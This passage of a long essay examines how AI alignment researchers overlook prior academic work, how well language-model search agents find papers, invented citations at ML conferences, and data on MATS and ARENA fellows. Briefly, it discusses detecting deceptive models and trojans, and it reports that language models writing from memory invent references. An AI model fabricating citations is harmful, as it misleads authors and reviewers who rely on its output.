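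The field may also have been slow to adopt a useful method. Arora and colleagues separated a word's meanings with sparse coding, which describes each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Alignment researchers began applying a closely related method, the sparse autoencoder, to language models in about 2022 and 2023. We can only guess whether better citations would have led them to it sooner.

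Peer review did not prevent the omission in 2017, since that article appeared in Distill, a peer-reviewed online journal.

Some of Casper's other parallels are looser. Casper compared explaining a network's mechanisms to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, and argued that solving toy problems by hand was unlikely to help with large models in either field. One reader agreed that interpretability researchers might learn from program synthesis but thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word. Another objected to Casper's claim that detecting deceptive models is almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants through the training data. This reader argued that what counts as deception depends on how a model reasons, and that a deceptive model may not behave very differently from an honest one.

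### A probe under another name

Casper also criticized a 2022 paper by Burns and colleagues, who wanted to find out what a language model represents as true without relying on what it says. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no, and trained a probe on the model's activations. The probe gives a probability *p* that the "yes" statement is true and a probability *q* that the "no" statement is. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

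(*p* + *q* − 1)<sup>2</sup> + min(*p*, *q*)<sup>2</sup>

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for both, because it is zero only when one of the probabilities is zero. The researchers don't need to label which statements are true.

Burns and colleagues called the method "contrast-consistent search" and described it as unsupervised. Casper would have preferred "contrastive probing" and "self-supervised", because the method needs pairs of true and false statements. Casper also complained that the paper did not engage with the literature on probes. That literature included a probe that Hoyt and colleagues had trained without ordinary supervision in 2021.

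The earlier work uses the same tool and also aims to do without labels, but that does not make this particular training objective a rediscovery. The main drawback is that people searching the literature for new kinds of probe may miss the paper. Casper called the points about naming "nitpicks". The paper's terminology did not change when it appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2023.

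### Finite factored sets and Pearl's theory of causes

A reader of Casper's critique suggested another rediscovery. The reader thought that discussions of causality on the Alignment Forum had hardly moved beyond Judea Pearl's 2008 textbook, and gave Scott Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets as an example.

Pearl's theory represents causes as arrows between variables that somebody has to choose beforehand. Garrabrant starts from a finite set of possible outcomes and asks how it can be factored. A factorization is a collection of ways to divide the outcomes such that choosing one part from each division always leaves exactly one outcome. Two coin tosses have four outcomes, and "first coin" and "second coin" factor them, because knowing both results fixes the outcome. So do "first coin" and "whether the coins match".

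The choice of factors determines which variables come first. One variable comes before another if it depends on only some of the factors that the other depends on. If the factors are the two coins, whether they match depends on both, so the first coin comes before matching. If the factors are instead the first coin and whether the coins match, the second coin depends on both, so matching comes before the second coin.

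One reader thought Garrabrant was reinventing causal representation learning, in which researchers try to learn suitable causal variables from raw data, and that academics were ahead. Another reader skimmed the survey offered as evidence and found only Pearl's usual theory. The first reader then narrowed the claim, saying that the two approaches are distinct but address the same question, and that no post on factored sets seemed to mention the newer literature. Someone replied that Garrabrant knows Pearl's work and explicitly builds on it, so his theory is more an extension than a distinct approach, and that the survey describes the problem of choosing variables without solving it.

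Both sides can be right, since Garrabrant knew Pearl's work well enough to extend it but may not have known what other researchers had done since. On this evidence, finite factored sets are not a rediscovery, but researchers in causal representation learning lack a comparison showing what the theory adds to their work.

### Debate and formal argumentation

In 2024, a researcher at Ericsson compared four alignment topics with academic AI research and concluded that alignment preprints often fail to cite highly relevant peer-reviewed papers that use different terms. Some authors might not have known about these papers, and others might have left them out deliberately. Cooperative AI, which studies how several AI systems can work together, was an exception, because one of its main preprints covered related fields well.

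One of the four topics was debate. "AI Safety via Debate" (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. Other researchers had been publishing on formal argumentative dialogues since the 1990s. These dialogues have rules for what each agent can claim, when it may assert, challenge or concede, and how to determine the outcome. The 2018 preprint doesn't mention this work.

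Irving and colleagues' debate proposal and the older protocols both involve a game of alternating statements with rules for winning, but they address different problems. Irving and colleagues asked whether people could use debate to train and supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't fully check. They argued theoretically that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time could settle much harder questions by hearing a debate than by checking a single answer. They would not have found this argument in the older protocols, but they could have found precise definitions of moves and outcomes there. Other researchers have since drawn on this literature to formalize two versions of debate.

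One reader replied that psychologists should know that research on mice exists, but a paper on human psychology doesn't always need a paragraph about it. Similarly, a paper explaining neural networks can reasonably leave out decision trees. The reader thought authors have more reason to cite earlier work when they propose a solution to a problem, because people will want to compare it with previous attempts. The Ericsson researcher answered that authors needn't cite everything generally relevant, but should do a quick search with similar keywords for closely related work.

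That search would still depend on the keywords. The Ericsson researcher recommended AI venues such as AAAI and AAMAS, conferences where work on logic and multi-agent systems has long been common. Even doctoral students who train neural networks may rarely read that work.

### Who left out the earlier work

The authors in these cases came from very different backgrounds.

| Work | Training | Where it appeared |
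|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neurons, 2017 | Olah, the lead author, has no degree | Peer-reviewed journal |
| Debate, 2018 | All three authors have PhDs | Preprint |
| Finite factored sets, 2021 | Garrabrant has a PhD in mathematics | Forum |
| Contrast-consistent search, 2022 | Burns was a doctoral student, with two professors as co-authors | Preprint, then conference |
| Refusal direction, 2024 | MATS project | Forum, then conference |

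Critics chose these cases, so they can't show whether people from one route miss prior work more often. They do show that a doctorate is not enough to prevent such complaints. The reader who criticized finite factored sets still thought academia had an advantage, because its culture rewards researchers for relating their work to earlier results. The reader named David Krueger's lab and the Causal Incentives Working Group as alignment researchers who do this more thoroughly as a result.

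An author may also leave out a paper they know well, as Arditi's team did. The same thing happened with causal scrubbing, which tests explanations of how a network works. Researchers replace the activations that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right and check whether the network's behavior changes. A reader of Casper's critique suspected that causal scrubbing duplicated work by Geiger, Icard and Potts on causal abstraction, which asks whether a simple model captures the causes and effects inside a network. A member of the causal scrubbing team replied that they had known this work before writing and considered it different in important ways, but had forgotten to cite it in the post and planned to correct this in the paper.

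Counting every missing reference as a failed search would misclassify both cases. To tell the two failures apart, a researcher would have to ask authors what they had read. Their answers may be unreliable, because authors accused of duplicating earlier work have a reason to remember reading it.

Some of the people in these disputes have since worked together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets out what the field had yet to solve, and its co-authors include Casper, Nanda, Geiger, two members of the causal scrubbing team and a researcher at MATS. It appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025. In such a mixed group, someone is more likely to notice a missing reference before reviewers see the draft.

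### A change of mind about related-work sections

Requiring a related-work section might keep authors from omitting papers they have read. One alignment researcher argued for this requirement on the forums in 2022 but had largely given up on it by 2026.

In 2022, research posts on LessWrong had short related-work sections or none. For example, Nanda's post on how a small network does modular arithmetic had none. John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds will tend to form the same concepts, cited physics and statistics but not similar work in machine learning. One researcher thought that many people were repeating academic work or would have benefited from knowing it. Writing a related-work section would require them to read that work and explain how their results differed. It would also make forum research more accessible to academics, some of whom might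 then join the field.

Some forum authors disliked the idea because they felt it would force them to share credit with academics. The researcher answered that a good related-work section often explains why the existing academic work is bad. Others thought academics had nothing useful to offer on such unusual topics. The researcher agreed that the literature rarely contains the exact answer someone needs, and that people who dismissed AI safety research as "already done in 1985" were generally wrong. But older papers often contain useful ideas.

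By 2026, alignment research had become more academic, so there was less need to push for related-work sections. The researcher had also lost faith in these sections after reviewing papers for machine learning conferences. Authors had to learn some names, but the requirement rarely led them to search systematically. Many sections seemed to badly misrepresent the papers they cited, or suggested that the author had read only the abstracts. Language models had made it possible to write a related-work section with even less reading.

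The researcher had also changed their mind about why junior people don't know the literature. Most think it is important, but they don't know how to read a paper quickly or check that they have understood an idea. Another formal requirement won't teach them these skills. The researcher now thinks it is more useful to teach the skills directly or to write literature reviews.

This is one reviewer's impression, from a post written very quickly, and nobody appears to have measured how often related-work sections in machine learning misdescribe their sources. It is consistent with the dissertations that Boote and Beile scored, whose authors had to review the literature but mostly synthesized it poorly. Even if the requirement doesn't make authors search, it may still be useful because it gives reviewers and readers a specific comparison to check. Arditi's team needed very little persuasion to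 write such a comparison because they had already done the reading.

### When rediscovery is worthwhile

Casper's critique assumes that reinventing an idea is wasteful. One reader strongly disagreed, arguing that reinventing and reframing ideas is valuable and that Casper had not presented the case for it fairly. When Casper asked for a better version of the argument, the reader linked to another post. Casper replied that the post did not justify redundant work in these cases, and that the separate terms for superposition had left people confused and insular.

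Rediscovering a result is easiest to justify when the purpose is to learn. Someone who derives a result sees which assumptions it needs, and for a small problem, deriving it can be faster than finding the right paper and learning its notation. A new description can also suggest experiments that the old one didn't.

Searching first pays off more for a long project than for a short one, and a simple formula shows by how much. Suppose that a search takes *c* hours and has a probability *p* of finding a result that makes the project unnecessary. The project would take *D* hours, and even if it turned out to be a duplicate, the researcher would learn as much from it as from *L* hours of other study. Searching first saves time on average if

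*p*(*D* − *L*) > *c*.

If *L* is half of a project's total hours, a two-hour search before a 20-hour weekend project is worthwhile only if it has more than a 20% chance of finding such a result. Before a 12-week fellowship project of 480 hours, the same search needs a chance above 0.8%, and a thorough 60-hour search needs one above 25%. So almost nobody should start a fellowship project without a quick search.

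This calculation understates the value of searching because it leaves out other people's time and papers that provide a baseline or a better method without making the project unnecessary. If 500 readers each lose half an hour because one idea has two names, they lose 250 hours in total, more than half the length of the fellowship.

A researcher can avoid much of this downside by working out the idea first and searching before publishing. By then, though, the researcher has named the idea and written a draft about it, and won't want to find an earlier version, so a colleague who didn't work on the project may search more honestly.

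## Finding prior work with language models

An author who doubts their own search can now have a language model repeat much of it instead of asking a colleague. Tests from 2026 suggest that models are good at finding papers that fit a clear description but much worse at finding useful work from another field.

### How a search agent works

Suppose a researcher asks which papers test whether reward models favor long answers. A literature-search agent first rewrites the question as several short queries, such as "reward model length bias", and sends them to paper indexes such as Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Some indexes match words, while others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The agent merges the results, reads the titles and abstracts, and keeps the papers that look relevant. It then checks the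 papers they cite and the papers that cite them, and often searches again with new terms it found. Finally, it ranks the papers and, in many tools, writes a summary with citations.

Following citations helps because important papers don't always resemble the search query. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) gives the example of the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That paper's title and abstract don't mention large language models, so a similarity search for that topic may rank it low. The project's agent adds any paper that at least two of its first results cite.

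Language models can search far more than a person would. In *ScholarQuest*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same two actions, searching an index and expanding a paper's citations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 64 actions per question and went through about 1,095 candidate papers. A person spending three minutes on each abstract would need about 55 hours to go through that many.

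The agent does most of the work of choosing search terms, chaining citations and screening papers. The researcher still has to ask a good question, notice when all the results come from one community, read the closest papers, run the baselines and say what is new. A summary doesn't replace the reading, because the researcher has to open the papers to check that it is accurate.

### How much the agents find

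Pan and colleagues used language models to write 1,111 computer science questions and to judge which papers answered each one. PaperScout, the best of three dedicated search agents, found 35% of the relevant papers, while Google Scholar found 10%. Expert reviewers corrected and extended the lists of answers for 100 of the questions. On those 100, GPT-5.6-Sol found 65% of the relevant papers and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42%.

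GPT-5.6-Sol found 82% of the papers when the question named a task, dataset or experimental setting, but only 41% when it set limits on what to include. One such question asked about copying data to remote sites and excluded local copies. All three dedicated agents searched for the excluded topic and found none of the eight relevant papers. Researchers checking whether their idea is new often ask questions with exclusions, for example about probes that work *without* labels.

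High recall can also come at the price of a very long list. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, took 250 computer science papers from June 2025 and tried to recover their reference lists. Ordinary keyword searches found less than 20% of the references. A system that also followed citations, then ranked the results with an embedding model called Qwen3, did much better:

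| Papers on the list | References found (recall) | Share of the list that the authors cited (precision) | Time to screen at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.6% | 16.8% | 1 hour |
| 100 | 22.2% | 8.0% | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 51.9% | 1.9% | 50 hours |
| 10,000 | Over 80% | About 0.3% | 500 hours |

(The last precision figure follows from the recall and the average of 37 references per paper.) Screening the longest list by hand would take longer than a 12-week fellowship. The system could also read the finished paper, an advantage no researcher has at the start of a project.

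A paper's reference list is a poor standard for judging a search. When a language model rated the references for relevance, only 51% were at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% of the papers on the best automatic lists of the same length. Human authors were also 2.5 times as likely to cite themselves or a direct collaborator. Some references that seemed irrelevant were justified, such as those crediting software or a standard algorithm. The comparison also favors the automatic lists because the model judged each reference by its title and abstract, which the automatic rankings also used.

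In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having 184 lead authors mark which earlier papers had helped or could have helped with their 207 recent computer science projects. The systems received only the question as it stood at the start of each project. The best embedding model put 48% of the helpful papers in its top 20. An agent built on GPT-4.1, an older model whose training data ended before any of the projects were published, reached 42%. Claude Fable 5.1 reached about 51%, although its training data may have included the finished papers.

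Pan and colleagues found that agents clearly beat a single search, but Kim and colleagues found no such benefit, probably because they set different tasks. Pan and colleagues' questions describe the papers to find, so an agent can check each result against the description. Kim and colleagues' questions describe an unsolved problem, and the papers that authors rejected resembled the question at least as closely as the ones they found helpful. Letting an agent read beyond the abstracts changed its recall by at most four percentage points. Giving an agent the title and abstract of the finished paper raised its recall on the projects' central questions from 39% to 50%. Kim and colleagues concluded that the hard part is knowing what to search for.

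A score of 100% on this test is unrealistic because the authors judged with hindsight and because, in a small check on one paper, co-authors picked out only 43–60% of the papers the first author had marked.

These three tests drew mostly or entirely on papers from the preprint server arXiv, so they don't show whether agents can find important posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. They also measured which papers the tools found, but not whether the tools' written summaries described those papers correctly.

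### Work in another field's vocabulary

In Kim and colleagues' test, 49.5% of the helpful papers came from outside the project's own subject area. Such papers are hard to find by hand. Experts interviewed for *DeepConnect* (2026), a project on interdisciplinary collaboration, said that searching with their own field's terms mostly returned work by their immediate peers, while unfamiliar terms often returned many irrelevant results.

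Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, tested how well software can find the source of an idea borrowed from another topic. They collected 1,300 cases of such borrowing from papers in 26 fields. In each case, a system was given the problem and ranked 151 candidate papers, one of which was the source of the idea. Random ranking would put that paper in the top ten 7% of the time. The best existing search models put it there 26% of the time, and SPECTER2, which was trained on scientific citations, did so 9% of the time. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a language model that compared the candidates directly, did so 81% of the time.

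Language models can therefore often recognize a useful paper from another field when shown it, but getting the paper onto the list is difficult. Language models also helped decide which answers counted as right in this test, which may have inflated MiMo's score.

Rewording the question has had mixed results. In one technique, a language model writes an imaginary paper that solves the problem, and the system searches for real papers that resemble it. This raised the success rate of a simple word-matching search from 16% to 44% in Jung and colleagues' test, but the same technique roughly halved recall in Kim and colleagues' test, which used an embedding model and a collection of 191,000 papers.

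Another approach is to remove each field's vocabulary before searching. The same method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements is called a Kalman filter in control engineering, Bayesian forecasting in the study of drug doses, and data assimilation in geoscience. Kulikowski (2026), in *Same Problem, Different Field*, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku describe what each of 109 papers computes without naming the field or any standard method. Searching these descriptions instead of the abstracts raised average precision, which is higher when correct matches rank near the top, from 0.222 to 0.513. Four embedding models designed for scientific papers did worse than plain word matching on the abstracts.

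Kulikowski built that test from methods already known to match. A more realistic test used a collection of 501 papers with the known matches removed. Three language models judged 8 of the 30 highest-ranked pairs to be genuine candidates, so a researcher would still have to reject the other 22. The models judged none of 30 random pairs to be genuine candidates.

These results suggest a two-stage search for someone working on reward models. First, the researcher asks a language model to describe the problem without jargon and name other fields that might share it. They then collect a few hundred abstracts from those fields' conferences and have the model screen them. Following citations is less likely to work here, because Gehrmann found that papers on reward models and on evaluation metrics rarely cite each other.

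### Quick reviews and invented references

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda recommends language models for quick literature reviews when an author doesn't already know the relevant work, and gives Gemini Deep Research as an example. Nanda adds that reading the literature oneself is "much better" but takes far longer and should have happened at the start of the project. The advice is for people already writing their paper, by which point it may be too late to add a missing baseline.

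An author who asks a language model for references has to check that they exist. A tool that searches a database normally returns real papers, but a model writing from memory can invent them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checked the references in 1.47 million preprints against large databases. The share without a match was fairly stable until late 2022, shortly before language models came into wide use, then rose sharply in 2023.

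Peer review has not kept invented references out of machine learning conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells a tool for detecting them, reported finding 50 after scanning 300 of the roughly 20,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. The company then scanned 4,841 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 invented references in just over 50 papers, or about 1.1% of those scanned. Some cite papers that don't exist, others give a real title with made-up authors, and two list the author as "Firstname Lastname".

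The NeurIPS board had told reviewers to flag such references. In a statement quoted in Goldman's *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (2026), it replied that an incorrect reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might, for instance, have asked a language model only to format a citation.

The real share at NeurIPS may be higher than GPTZero found. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, found that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. They counted a reference only if the work didn't exist or the author list was substantially wrong, and ignored errors in the year or venue. GPTZero published only cases that a person had confirmed, which may explain part of the difference.

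NLP conferences have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked every paper from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one reference to a work that doesn't exist. Half of these papers were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences.

Organizers have responded by rejecting papers. ICLR (2025) warned authors that they were responsible for anything a language model wrote for them. ICLR (2026) used software to check submissions' references. The software wrongly flagged many of them, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed nonexistent reference and allowed authors to appeal. In 2026, ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after experts confirmed that some of their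 references didn't exist. The authors have to go through the normal resubmission process.

A fellow whose program produces one paper could lose the main result of several months' work this way. Russinovich and colleagues' software checked references for about four cents per paper in one large scan. But such software only confirms that a reference exists, so it would pass a related-work section that cites real papers and misdescribes all of them.

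### What people learn when they delegate

Newcomers who delegate may also learn less. In the best-known experiment, which involved about 1,000 high school students, Bastani and colleagues gave some of them free use of GPT-4 during math practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) recounts that these students did 48% better than the others on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without AI.

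Adults show a similar pattern on short tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give them the answer. Those who had used the assistant later did worse without it and gave up more easily. Liu and colleagues also found worse performance without AI in experiments that included reading tasks, which are closer to what researchers do.

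Effort seems to matter, though the evidence is weaker. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) studied people solving logic puzzles. Those who asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone, and those who reasoned more on their own improved more. But participants chose when to ask, so those who asked may have been struggling already. More effort isn't always better. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) discusses a semester-long trial with 329 students, in which novices who got only prompts to reflect on their work often didn't act on those prompts.

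None of these experiments asked anyone to search a literature. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of the field, includes studies of medical interns, programming students and schoolchildren, but these people were learning material that their teachers already knew. Researchers often work on questions without a known answer, and they choose their own tools. They may never have to search without AI, in which case losing some skill at writing queries would do them little harm. But they would still need to judge papers in order to check what the AI gives them, so losing practice at that would do more harm.

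### What cheap search changes for each route

A simple model shows how search tools could change how a doctorate compares with a fellowship. Suppose a researcher finds a share *f* of the relevant papers and correctly judges a share *j* of those. Out of 100 relevant papers, the researcher makes good use of 100*fj*.

| | Share found | Share judged correctly | Papers used well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral graduate, without a tool | 70% | 80% | 56 |
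| Former fellow, without a tool | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| Doctoral graduate, with a tool | 80% | 80% | 64 |
| Former fellow, with a tool | 80% | 50% | 40 |

These numbers are invented, on the assumption that the doctoral graduate starts with an advantage in both skills. The tool helps the fellow much more, so the graduate's lead falls from 2.8 times as many papers to 1.6 times as many. The remaining lead comes entirely from better judgment.

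A tool may not bring both people to the same level. Kim and colleagues' agent did better when it had more information about the project's direction, so researchers who can describe their problem well will probably get better results from the same tool. A doctorate may help them do that, but so may a background in another field, which many fellows have.

A tool that finds papers saves a modest amount of time if the researcher still reads them. In the earlier example, it would save ten hours of the 60-hour review, the same as a complete reading list from a mentor. A fellow could save far more time by letting a model read the papers too, but would then miss most of the practice in judging them.

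Doctoral students can also use a model to skip the reading. A student at Edinburgh could have a model draft most of the first-year literature review, and the supervisor might not notice. That would be riskier at Georgia Tech, because the student also has to answer three professors' technical questions about the papers in person. Fellows face questions at a poster session, but the visitors don't decide whether the fellows pass.

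Search tools matter least at ARENA, where the staff have already chosen the papers. Participants learn by working through the code themselves, so the greater risk is that they let a model write it.

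## What data on participants and their papers show

The comparison of a doctoral graduate with a former fellow used invented numbers because measured ones do not seem to exist. ARENA and MATS have published a lot about their participants, but nearly all of it concerns degrees, jobs and papers. These figures are good evidence of how much the two routes overlap, but they reveal little about how well anyone uses earlier research.

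### How many participants have doctoral training

Twelve of the 26 people on ARENA's June 2026 course had or were pursuing a doctorate. ARENA counted eight people as doctoral students by current occupation and another eight as coming from AI safety jobs or fellowships. Many of the academics came from other sciences, such as epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics.

The share is lower at MATS but still substantial. In summer 2023, for example, 13% of fellows had a PhD and 10% were in a PhD program (MATS, 2023).

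| Group | People | Share with a doctorate or working toward one |
|---|---|---|
| MATS fellows, summer 2023 | 60 | 23% |
| MATS fellows, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 28% |
| MATS alumni from 2021–23, surveyed in 2024 | 72 | At least 20% |
| MATS extension fellows, about five months afterward | 18 | At least 22% |
| ARENA participants, June 2026 | 26 | 46% |

Two of the figures are minimums because the alumni survey reported only completed degrees and the follow-up of extension fellows reported only who was pursuing a PhD at the time.

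People also move between fellowships and doctorates. Among the alumni whom MATS quotes from its 2024 survey, one was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford and still working on research that began at MATS. Another had returned to a PhD at Imperial College and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project. A third was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic. If any of them later writes an excellent related-work section, the fellowship and the doctorate may both have contributed to it.

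A residency that MATS launched in August 2026 may soon make the routes even harder to separate. It lasts 6 to 24 months and is for up to 30 experienced researchers a year. One track is open to recent PhDs who want an alternative to a postdoc, and another offers a two-year staff position to people who would rather not do a PhD or postdoc.

Many people also attend more than one short program. An analysis of 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine late-stage fellowships found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Of the 218 people from MATS, 33 had done another fellowship before it and 15 had done one afterward. Thirteen people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, and seven between MATS and ARENA. The published tables don't include degrees or papers, and the 218 MATS profiles amount to only about a third of the alumni MATS has today.

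### What mixed training and selection do to a comparison

Suppose doctoral training raises average recall from 50% to 60%. If a quarter of the fellows in a study already have doctoral training, the fellows will average 52.5%, and the gap between them and the doctoral group will be 7.5 percentage points instead of 10. A researcher who ignores this overlap will underestimate the effect of doctoral training and may miss it.

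Selection can bias the result in either direction. MATS accepted 33% of first-stage applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Counting only applicants who completed every stage, the 2025 figure was about 7%. ARENA had 571 applications for its June 2026 course, which started with 27 participants. People who get through such filters may already have been unusually good at reading and writing papers, so a strong related-work section by a fellow doesn't show that the program taught them to write one.

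Doctoral programs also select their students, giving more weight to academic record. Because MATS has become much harder to get into, comparing its 2022 and 2025 fellows would confuse changes in the program with changes in who was admitted.

### MATS's totals and surveys

In August 2026, MATS reported 631 alumni, more than 215 publications and more than 17,000 citations. It also reported that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. MATS gives the program's h-index as 59.

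In its earlier call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS reported 446 fellows, more than 150 papers and more than 7,400 citations. Between the two announcements, papers grew by about 43% and citations by about 130%, raising the average from roughly 49 citations per paper to 79. Most of the papers already existed at the time of the first announcement. They gained citations because other researchers had more time to cite them, not because their related-work sections had improved.

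The totals group together fellows with and without doctorates, and lead authors and people who may have run only one experiment. They also don't show what the same people would have published without MATS.

MATS's 2024 alumni survey covered its first four programs, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, which implies that about 85 alumni didn't reply. MATS reports that 68% of those respondents had published alignment research during or since the program. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the nonrespondents had published, to 85%, if all of them had.

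The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post (45%), which does not need a related-work section. Asked how MATS had affected their publications, 78% of respondents thought they possibly or probably would not have happened without the program, but only 8% thought MATS had made them much better. One alumnus came close to describing prior-work habits, saying that the biggest benefit was a better picture of the alignment field, picked up from seminars, peers, mentors and people at parties. This knowledge is useful, but it could come entirely from what other people had read.

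MATS also published a retrospective on the extension that ran from April to July 2024. Of the 36 fellows, 16 answered a survey near the end and 18 answered another about five months later. About 75% had published their research in some form, including blog posts and code repositories. Either 57% or about 43% of the cohort had a conference or peer-reviewed paper, because MATS describes the 57% figure once as a share of the whole cohort and once as a share of those who had published.

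The same retrospective contains the only direct evidence of missed prior work in these reports. Some new fellows were extending the research of an earlier MATS fellow, but at first they didn't know about or weren't in touch with that person. MATS thinks an early introduction to discuss the earlier work would have saved them several weeks, a large part of a four-month extension. It considered tracking past and current projects in more detail, and expected mentors to point fellows to relevant work. This is a single case that staff happened to notice, so it doesn't show how often fellows miss earlier work, only that they can miss it even when it comes from their own program.

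### The May 2026 selection analysis

The most detailed figures are in *MATS fellow selection*, a set of 31 analyses dated May 10, 2026. It has no named author, but MATS staff or someone working with them probably wrote it, because it uses application files, mentor ratings and alumni records that outsiders would not normally have.

Its text sometimes contradicts its tables. The text of *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that the share of applicants with doctorates shrank modestly. In the table, the share rises from 20% to 28% over four cohorts and then drops to 8% in summer 2026. But the summer 2026 percentages add up to only 75%, so the education of a quarter of the applicants is missing, and the drop may not be real. The text is also inconsistent about missing data, since *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* describes filling gaps with averages, while the publication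 analysis describes leaving out incomplete records. The tables are probably more reliable than the text, but they need checking too.

*Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts the papers that fellows published after joining MATS. It assigns each person to the latest phase they attended, so the rows for main programs exclude people who went on to the extension. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

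| Latest phase | Fellows | Published at least once | Median papers | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 26 | 54% | 1 | 41.7 |
| Its extension | 25 | 76% | 1 | 45.9 |
| Summer 2024 | 42 | 62% | 1 | 33.0 |
| Its extension | 33 | 94% | 3 | 37.8 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 27 | 70% | 2 | 10.3 |
| Its extension | 46 | 80% | 2 | 18.9 |
| Summer 2025 | 21 | 48% | 0 | 0.9 |
| Its extension | 75 | 63% | 1 | 8.3 |
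| Winter 2026 | 87 | 14% | 0 | 2.2 |

The figures at the bottom are low mostly because those fellows had had less time to publish. Fellows from winter 2026 had had about six months, while those from summer 2024 had had about two years.

In all four cohorts with an extension, the fellows who took it were more likely to publish. Across these cohorts, 134 of the 179 fellows who took the extension (75%) had published, compared with 69 of the 116 who didn't (59%). The extra months surely help people finish papers, but MATS awards extensions partly on the mentor's endorsement, so the fellows who get one may already have had more promising projects.

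The analysis also includes an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyzes 106 of the 123 responses but gives no response rate. Alumni chose whether to take part, so successful ones would be expected to be overrepresented. Yet in the two cohorts that began in summer 2024 and winter 2024–25, including extension fellows, 39 of 53 respondents (74%) reported a publication, compared with 113 of 148 (76%) in the analysis of papers. The similar shares don't rule out overrepresentation, because alumni had several more months to publish before the analysis of papers than before the survey.

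Respondents could also name the ways in which MATS had helped them. The text puts connections and a stronger resume ahead of skills, but the table has skills first:

| Way MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger resume | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

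The top category combines research skills with technical ones. All 32 people could have meant that they had become better programmers.

### Research plans and mentor ratings

MATS grades a research plan from each fellow during the program. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* used rank correlations to test whether fellows with better plans publish more. A correlation of 1 would mean that fellows rank in the same order by plan score as by publications, and 0 would mean that the two rankings have no consistent relationship.

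| Cohort | Fellows | Plan score and having any publication | Plan score and number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Summer 2025 | 100 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

With about 100 fellows, chance alone often produces correlations as large as 0.2 in either direction, so all six values are compatible with zero. The three correlations with having any publication have a weighted average of about 0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.12. The relationship could be weakly positive but is unlikely to be strong.

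This doesn't mean that planning or knowing the literature is useless. The 2024 instructions for the plan had no section on related work, so fellows could score high without a good search. Most winter 2026 fellows had not had time to publish, so there were few publications for the scores to predict. Fellows may also have changed projects after writing their plans.

Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, but not separately on knowledge of the literature. A mentor might consider it under domain skill or AI safety knowledge, but a fellow can know a lot about the arguments for AI risk without having read the paper closest to their own experiment.

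Even a separate rating for literature knowledge might not have helped much. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in mentors' four ratings, depending on the cohort. If the ratings were unrelated, the largest factor would account for about 25%. If every pair of ratings is equally correlated, the observed shares imply correlations of about 0.47 to 0.59. Mentors who like a fellow's experiments apparently tend to rate the fellow highly on everything else too, so a fellow who worked quickly and read very little could still get a good rating for knowledge.

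Mentors and plan graders did not agree much either. The correlation between plan scores and mentors' average ratings was 0.23 in winter 2024–25, 0.11 in summer 2025 and 0.06 in winter 2026.

Information from the applications predicted mentor ratings somewhat better. It explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the same three cohorts, according to the table in *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, although the text gives a figure below 25% for every cohort. These numbers cover only people who got in. If nearly every fellow has strong application scores, the scores can't explain much of the variation in fellows' ratings, even if they would separate fellows from rejected applicants very well.

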